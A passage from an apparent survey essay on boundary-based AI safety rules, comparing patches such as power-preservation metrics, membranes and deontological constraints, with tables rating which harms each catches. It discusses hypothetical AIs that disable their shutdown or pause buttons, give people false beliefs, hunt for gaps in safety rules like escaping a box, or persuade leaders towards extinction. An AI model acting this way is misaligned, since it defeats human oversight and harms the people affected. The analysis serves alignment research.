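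People do manage to help friends whose preferences change, usually without a theory, and this gives Carroll and colleagues some hope. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests instead holding an AI to the standards of its social role, which the people it affects would help negotiate. A good assistant would mention the total cost of a loan whatever the borrower currently wants to hear. This approach seems promising for the assistant that secretly earns a commission. It helps less when the AI is openly a salesman, since people disagree about how much a salesman must disclose without being asked.

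### Keeping people's options open

The last patch ignores what people want and measures what they could achieve. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, define a person's power in bits as

W = log₂ Σ over all goals *g* of V(*g*)²

where V(*g*) is the probability that the person reaches goal *g* if they pursue it. (The exponent can be any number above 1, and 2 is the value they used in their experiment.) Someone who can bring about either of two outcomes for certain has log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses has four possible outcomes, each with probability ½, which gives log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits. The square makes reliable options worth more than gambles.

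The AI doesn't have to guess anyone's actual goal. Heitzig and Potham tested this in a small grid world where a locked door separated a simulated person from part of the map. In all five training runs, the AI learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way, though it had no information about where the person wanted to go.

The AI adds up 2^(−W) across the whole population and tries to keep the total low. This protects people who have little power. If two people have one bit of power each, no gain to one of them can make up for taking away the other's last choice. A further adjustment discourages the AI from trading people's power now against their power later.

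With three people, that protection fails. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe have one bit each, so the total is ½ + ½ + ½ = 1.5. If the AI takes away Chloe's only choice and gives Ana and Ben eight options each, the total falls to 1 + ⅛ + ⅛ = 1.25, which counts as an improvement. Heitzig and Potham allow a stronger aversion to inequality by replacing 2^(−W) with 2^(−ξW). With ξ = 10, it would take large gains to at least 1,024 others who also started with one bit to outweigh Chloe's loss. This would protect her in a small village, but a city has enough people for their gains to outweigh her loss. The night watchman's minimum would protect her in either place, but it would ignore nearly everyone else.

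The measure has other odd consequences, most of which Heitzig and Potham describe. The AI will usually disable a button that destroys it, because pressing the button would permanently deprive people of its help. If it considers itself helpful enough, it may disable the pause button too. It might also give people false beliefs about one another when accurate beliefs would leave everyone less able to achieve things. Penalizing the gap between what people expect of others and what those others do could reduce that incentive.

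The measure mostly doesn't count persuasion itself. A resident who now supports the data centre could still vote against it, so her power is the same. The measure better captures the harm to the man playing the game, since losing his savings closes off many of his options. The AI would offer him something dangerous only if it expected that he probably wouldn't hurt himself with it.

The measure should help most with structural change, but V(*g*) includes everything a person can do with the AI's assistance. A man who can reach 16 goals by asking an AI, and only one without it, has 4 bits of power as long as the AI serves him, even if he could no longer feed himself alone. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* handles this better by counting only what a person can guarantee whatever the AI says. Heitzig and Potham suggest instead making the AI assume a small chance that it will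 one day act at random or even try to reduce people's power. It would then have a reason to make sure enough engineers can still run the power grid without it.

### The patches compared

The table rates how well the main patches, including those that redraw boundaries, detect the four kinds of harm. "Catches" means a patch would detect typical cases if its designers made sensible choices, and "partly" means it would detect only some of them. The ratings are judgements based on the worked examples, because few of these patches have been tested in practice.

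| Patch | Persuasion | Shared resources | Consented harm | Structural change | What somebody has to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal limits for the senses | Partly | Misses | Partly | Misses | What counts as normal |
| Ban on communication | Partly | Misses | Partly | Misses | Which systems are superhuman, and what is a message |
| Boundaries around groups and resources | Misses | Catches | Misses | Partly | Who belongs, and how much each may take |
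| Consent protocols | Misses | Misses | Partly | Misses | When to ask again |
| Budget for total influence | Partly | Misses | Partly | Misses | The baseline and the limit |
| Thresholds for a society | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Every threshold |
| Warnings and disclosure | Partly | Misses | Partly | Misses | What to reveal |
| Resource floors | Misses | Catches | Misses | Partly | Which resources, and how much of each |
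| Night watchman with wider duties | Partly | Partly | Misses | Partly | What counts as lock-in or foul play |
| Counterfactual harm | Partly | Partly | Catches | Partly | The default action and what is good for people |
| Path-specific objectives | Partly | Misses | Partly | Misses | What is delicate, and the default action |
| Veto for every set of preferences | Catches, but often forbids everything | Misses | Partly | Misses | Which preferences a person could come to have |
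| Preserving people's power | Misses | Partly | Partly | Partly | Which goals count, and how to weigh people |

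## Whether the gap can be closed in principle

None of these patches catches all four harms, but that doesn't prove no patch could. Critics of boundary rules have therefore looked for arguments that would also apply to patches nobody has thought of yet.

### Different histories, same verdict

Suppose a rule judges what happens only by a list of boundary quantities, such as the infiltration at each step. Write *b*(*h*) for the values of those quantities in a history *h*, and *f* for whatever the rule does with them. Then

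if *b*(*h*₁) = *b*(*h*₂), then *f*(*b*(*h*₁)) = *f*(*b*(*h*₂))

The rule must give the two histories the same verdict, even if everyone thrives in one and suffers in the other. Making *f* cleverer doesn't help, because it never receives the information that distinguishes them. (Infiltration depends on probabilities, so a history here includes how likely each event was.)

Such pairs exist for all four harms:

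| Harm | Harmless history | Harmful history | Infiltration in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | An assistant states three true facts about the cheaper loan, and the borrower takes it | It states three true facts about the dearer loan, and she takes that one | 0 bits |
| Shared resources | Ten systems each take 10 units of fish per period | They each take 12, and the fish run out | 0 bits |
| Consented harm | With the patient's consent, a doctor flips a coin to choose between two equally good drugs | With the same consent, the coin decides between two drugs that each destroy a different organ | 1 bit |
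| Structural change | Companies hand their work to AI but keep engineers who could take over again | They hand over the same work and let those engineers go | 0 bits |

In the third row, the doctor gives the drug while the patient is asleep. Each drug leaves its own traces in her body, so an observer who doesn't know how the coin landed lacks 1 bit of information about her condition. Infiltration is 1 bit whether the traces are harmless or fatal.

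davidad's prediction-error test would probably separate the two drug histories, because a patient with a failing liver no longer behaves as a model of a typical person predicts. To defeat that test, a critic could use the habit-forming game instead. One man plays for an hour a week and another loses his savings, but a good model of ordinary people would include both kinds of player.

So each pair works only against a particular definition. If the rule also includes the number of fish in the lake, it can distinguish the two members of the second pair, and the critic has to find another pair. A pair exists exactly when the quantities on the list don't determine whether anyone has suffered harm. The argument is therefore a good way to expose an incomplete list, but it can't prove that every list is incomplete.

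Survival figures have the same limitation. Richens and colleagues compare two treatments that these figures can't distinguish, and prove that algorithms limited to such figures will pursue harmful policies after certain changes in circumstances. But their causal model supplies the missing information.

A rule that can't distinguish two histories can still forbid both. A ban on speech stops the good advice about the loan along with the bad. That is wasteful but compatible with the deontic sufficiency hypothesis, which requires only that a clean record make humanity's survival very probable, even if some harmless histories don't have one. To refute the hypothesis, a critic would have to describe a history with a clean record in which humanity dies, and show that such histories aren't very unlikely.

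### Too narrow or too wide

In the discussion of *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, the sceptic expects membranes to be either too narrow to protect people or too wide to work without implied consent. The sceptic also makes the stronger claim that no reasonably precise definition of a membrane can both be useful for analysis and come close to guaranteeing safety. Another participant suggests that an agent could get around a narrow membrane by killing a person's family or isolating him.

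The sceptic's example of an absurdly wide membrane is a person who claims his "entire state", meaning a US state. Another participant took the phrase to mean everything stored in a person that influences what he does, and wasn't convinced that such a membrane would be absurd. The sceptic then agreed that nobody had shown it would be absurd. That participant also objected that the sceptic never gave a step-by-step argument covering all possible membranes. The dilemma is still a prediction based on a few examples, though the failures of the definitions tried so far support it.

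A wide boundary is also less contradictory when only an AI has to respect it. If a man in Ohio claimed the whole state, his neighbours could still walk through it while the AI stayed out. But if people in every state did the same, the AI would have nowhere left to act. Before it could deliver a parcel, somebody would have to decide whose permission it needed. So a wide boundary is possible, but the AI would lose most of its usefulness and could regain it mainly through people's consent.

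A related conjecture in the thread is that a randomly chosen condition on the state of a membrane, if it ignores what is inside, will very probably be too weak to stop an adversary from damaging the inside or so strict that the condition itself does damage. "Damage" here means moving towards a state that the being inside would disprefer. Nobody has proved this. The participant who proposed it calls it a counting argument and hopes that someone will find a proof.

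Even if the conjecture were proved, a designer might still find a safety rule that works, because the proof would be about conditions on average and nobody chooses a safety rule at random. The proof also wouldn't directly apply to Critch's formula, which refers to a person's inner state but ignores whether that state is good for her or what she wants. If the conjecture is right, designers may have to take some account of people's welfare or wants, which they chose boundaries partly to avoid.

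### An AI that wants to hurt someone

A designer can patch the case of Steve's enemy, who secretly hurts minds that Steve cares about, once somebody has thought of it. The commenter who invented Steve worries more about an AI that wants to hurt him and can think of attacks that no human can. Patching every gap people can find would probably be worthless against such an AI. The commenter compares this patching to keeping an AI in a box by blocking every escape route humans can imagine.

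An AI looking for gaps has an advantage over the people patching them, because it needs to find only one that they missed. Suppose 20 gaps remain after people have patched all the ones they found, and the AI has a 10% chance of discovering each. The chance that it finds at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

In the commenter's scenario, the AI's hostility comes from people, even though its developers succeed at what they set out to do. They build it to carry out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. A small group of fanatics believes that heretics deserve eternal torture, and the method of combining everyone's wishes happens to give this group control. The AI's goal is then to hurt Steve, and it is very good at finding ways around his membrane.

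davidad has a partial answer to this. He contrasts formal verification with the "whack-a-mole" of ordinary debugging, because a proof covers every way in which a plan could break the specification, including ways nobody has thought of. But the proof only covers violations of the specification. If a plan hurts Steve without violating it, the proof will still be valid. A commenter on davidad's post adds that any AI capable of finding such a plan puts adversarial pressure on the theorem it has to satisfy.

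The commenter's own remedy is to prevent the hostility by giving each person meaningful influence over which preferences about them an AI adopts. Steve could then resist a goal such as "punish Steve", and everyone else would have the same protection. This would mean giving up on an AI that simply does what a group wants.

Drawing the line here seems to protect Steve better than drawing it at his skin, but it leaves hard cases. A goal such as "punish heretics" doesn't name him, so someone must decide whether it is about him. Many other preferences concern two people at once, such as the wish that Steve leave Ana alone. An AI with no preferences about Steve could still flood his valley to make a reservoir. The remedy mainly addresses an AI that would otherwise want to hurt him, and the commenter says membranes may be useful when no such AI is involved.

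### Moral theories that permit extinction

D'Alessandro (2024) argues in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* that giving an AI a full theory of duties, rather than only boundaries, might not make it safer. Deontological theories judge acts mainly by duties and permissions instead of by how good their results are. D'Alessandro examines three kinds of deontological theory and finds a way each could lead to disaster.

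Moderate deontology gives much more weight to causing harm than to causing an equal benefit. Suppose a typical life contains 100 units of benefit and 40 of harm, and harms count five times as much as benefits. Creating that life scores 100 − 5 × 40 = −100, so on this view having a child is wrong. An AI that accepted this view might expect people to use it to fill the galaxy with new lives. If it wanted above all to minimise its own future wrongdoing, it could conclude that painlessly killing about 10¹⁰ living people was better than helping to create 10²³ or more new ones.

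Counting harms only twice as much would give 100 − 80 = 20, which would make having children permissible. D'Alessandro considers this repair but points out that the closer the weights on harms and benefits get, the more the theory resembles a rule to simply seek good outcomes.

Contractualist theories base morality on principles people could reasonably accept. Under some versions, having children is objectionable because a child can't consent beforehand to the harms of being alive. Under non-aggregative theories, two deaths are not worse than one. One version uses a weighted coin flip to choose whom to save, so in a choice between losing everyone and losing half of humanity, the chance of extinction would be one in three.

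A boundary-respecting AI would not carry out the killing, because that would violate people's boundaries. But D'Alessandro also describes quieter routes that might not violate them. An AI could try to persuade people to stop having children, and it might need to convince only a small group of leaders who could persuade or coerce everyone else. Or it could acquire a large share of the resources civilisation needs and refuse to sell them at affordable prices. In both plans, the AI itself would act through permitted channels. davidad's system would have no motive for either plan, because it would be given bounded tasks and not a theory about whether people should exist.

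D'Alessandro also discusses an argument from Mogensen and MacAskill that creates a problem for very broad boundary rules. Everyday acts slightly change when people conceive children, and so which children are born. Someone who delays a driver by a minute may therefore help to cause every harm in the lives of somebody's descendants. An AI that had to avoid every boundary violation its acts led to could hardly do even simple tasks, such as delivering a parcel. davidad's finite time limit would exclude most of these later effects. D'Alessandro instead accepts the answer that causing harm is no worse than allowing it when the act doesn't raise anyone's prior risk of suffering harm.

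Adding a strict rule against catastrophe to a moral theory isn't simple either. Nearly every act has some chance of causing serious harm, so a rule against taking any such chance would forbid nearly everything. A rule that only forbids acts above some probability of harm gives the AI no guidance when every option exceeds that probability, such as when it must choose between a thousand deaths and extinction. davidad's proposal avoids part of this problem because its features have degrees, and a plan that fails the check is never released. But if an AI already runs the power grid, withholding its next plan may also kill people.

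### Which of the harms could end humanity?

Defenders of boundary rules can reply that the hypothesis is only about existential safety, so most of the harms in the earlier examples, such as bad loans, fall outside it. The strength of this reply depends on which of the four kinds of harm could reach an existential scale.

Structural change could refute the deontic feasibility hypothesis. In a thought experiment that a commenter also describes in *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis*, an AI stops maintaining the economy, and everyone dies while their boundaries stay intact. This outcome has the form of a counterexample, but the thought experiment includes no estimate of how likely it is.

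Losing a shared resource could also end humanity if everyone depends on it. A poisoned atmosphere could kill everyone, whereas an empty aquifer ruins only the valley that relies on it. One participant in the membrane discussion imagines a billion AIs that each release a little toxic gas. As with the thousand delivery vans, each could stay within its own limit while the total became lethal. davidad's list of constructive goals includes keeping the atmosphere hospitable, so it already covers this case. A vital resource that nobody has thought to list would be a bigger problem for the hypothesis.

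To cause a catastrophe, persuasion would have to do much more than change opinions. One possibility is voluntary extinction, which D'Alessandro argues would still be a catastrophe because people would have chosen it under pressure from a highly motivated and perhaps superhumanly persuasive AI. The experiments so far have shown much smaller effects, on opinions and petition signatures. A more likely danger is that persuasion speeds up another process, for example by convincing a few ministers to hand over essential systems.

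Consented harm seems least likely to reach existential scale by itself, since people would have to agree to it almost everywhere. If a few leaders consent on behalf of everyone else, the problem is structural. The case of the man who lost his savings to a game therefore doesn't count against the hypothesis, although it is a good reason not to call the AI safe in the everyday sense.

The reply also depends on how long the rule has to last. *Safety First*, a collection of davidad's statements on the hypothesis, includes a 2023 explanation of his plan in which the prohibitions need to keep people safe for only a few weeks, until someone finds a better solution. According to that explanation, relying on a partial solution for decades could be risky. But davidad's original architecture allows for a time limit of decades. If people hand over 5% of their remaining decisions each year, they hand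 over less than 1% of them in eight weeks and about 79% in 30 years. So a boundary rule could leave out slow change if it had to last only a few weeks, but not if it had to last decades.

### Boundaries as one principle among several

davidad's wider plan doesn't rely on boundaries alone. He takes from Cullity the separation of concern, respect and cooperation, and in *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* he explains how boundaries might help with the third. An AI might understand people's minds so well that it treats them like the background characters in a video game, whose every move the program can predict. Boundaries could instead identify the humans, and the AI would then have to treat each of them as a player in a cooperative game.

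If this worked, it would address structural change more directly than any measure of infiltration, because people who are players in the game have to share in its decisions. But davidad says he hasn't thought much about this direction, and he doesn't explain how the players would bargain or what would stop people from bargaining away their influence. The aim would be to defend a short list of principles, using boundaries to specify whom they protect.

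The commenter who described the abandoned economy reaches a similar view from the opposite starting point. They think people could formalise membranes but doubt that this would produce a single winning rule. They suggest that duties, virtues and consequences could all be engineering techniques for producing ethical behaviour. Killing Hitler in 1940, for example, would have crossed his boundary, but most of the people affected would have approved. Another participant wonders whether the theory would then have to minimise boundary violations overall, but dislikes how close this is to utilitarianism.

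### Is a partial rule better than none?

A complete specification of what people value may be impossible to write, let alone check. davidad argues that people's informal judgements are inconsistent, even between situations that should be equivalent, so it is better to find a formal property that limits the worst outcomes and guarantees a basic minimum. He thinks laws have done something like this by drawing increasingly precise lines around acts that are definitely bad. He also hopes people can review a long specification piece by piece, just as each of Google's several billion lines of code has been reviewed by at least three people at the company.

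Laws are an encouraging example, but they rely on judges to interpret them and legislatures to change them when somebody finds a gap. A fixed specification for a very capable AI would need some equivalent that worked before a mistake became irreversible.

A complete list of values would not necessarily be safe either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) finds conditions under which an AI can cause a catastrophe even though its goal includes every attribute people care about, because the trade-offs between them are wrong. Suppose, for example, that an AI divides 100 units of water between crops and drinking, and its goal weights crops at 1.1 and drinking at 1. It gets the highest score by giving everything to the crops. If the fields could absorb only 60 units, 40 would be left to drink, so the outcome depends on what is possible as well as on the weights. A hard minimum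 for drinking water would prevent this disaster even if the weights were wrong.

A commenter on *Safety First* doubts that people have to choose between a short rule and a rich one. The instructions for keeping an orangutan alive might fill a few hundred pages, but language models can handle far more. If developers can stop an AI from killing everyone, they can probably tell it to check with them before doing anything it expects people to dislike. The commenter expects this instruction to fail under strong optimisation unless something else supports it. The instruction would still help in cases the formal rule ignores, such as the loan, and it wouldn't weaken the formal check.

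### Does an AI have to look for the gaps?

The argument about Steve assumes an AI that wants to hurt him. An AI without hostile aims might never search for a way around his boundary, so an imperfect rule might be enough. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives reasons for and against this hope in an essay on how human-like an AI's motives must be for it to be safe.

He is hopeful because a constraint can work as a filter. An AI that only has to recognise cats can classify nearly all ordinary pictures correctly even if its concept of a cat is slightly strange, whereas one that has to produce the most cat-like image possible may exploit every flaw in its concept. Similarly, an AI that rejects dishonest plans needn't share exactly our idea of honesty, provided the two ideas agree in the situations it meets.

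But Carlsmith also takes seriously the problem researchers call the nearest unblocked neighbour. If an AI strongly pursues a long-term goal and a rule blocks one route, it will tend to find a similar route that the rule permits. The danger is greatest when many routes are open. He also thinks a constraint should have a finite weight rather than be absolute. The weight should be high enough to outweigh the AI's incentive to seek power, but not so high that the AI becomes too cautious about breaking the constraint to be useful.

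An AI may also do damage without looking for gaps. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) contains a proof about goals that include only some of the things people value. If the AI's score always rises with the things the goal includes, and the process of improving that score settles down, everything the goal leaves out ends at its lowest possible level. For example, an irrigation system rewarded only for crops keeps pumping groundwater as long as each extra unit improves the harvest, whatever the effect on the town.

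The proof assumes that the AI keeps improving its score wherever it can. davidad's cap on the reward for extra certainty and his time limit are meant to prevent that, and a resource floor would raise the lowest level the water could reach. These provisions protect the town more than the absence of hostile aims does, because an AI can often cause harm through the gaps in a boundary rule just by pursuing its goal in the ordinary way. A sales system learns that some facts sell more loans, and a bank's AI approves applications faster than the staff did. Carlsmith's filter can tolerate errors in unusual cases, but cases like these are routine.
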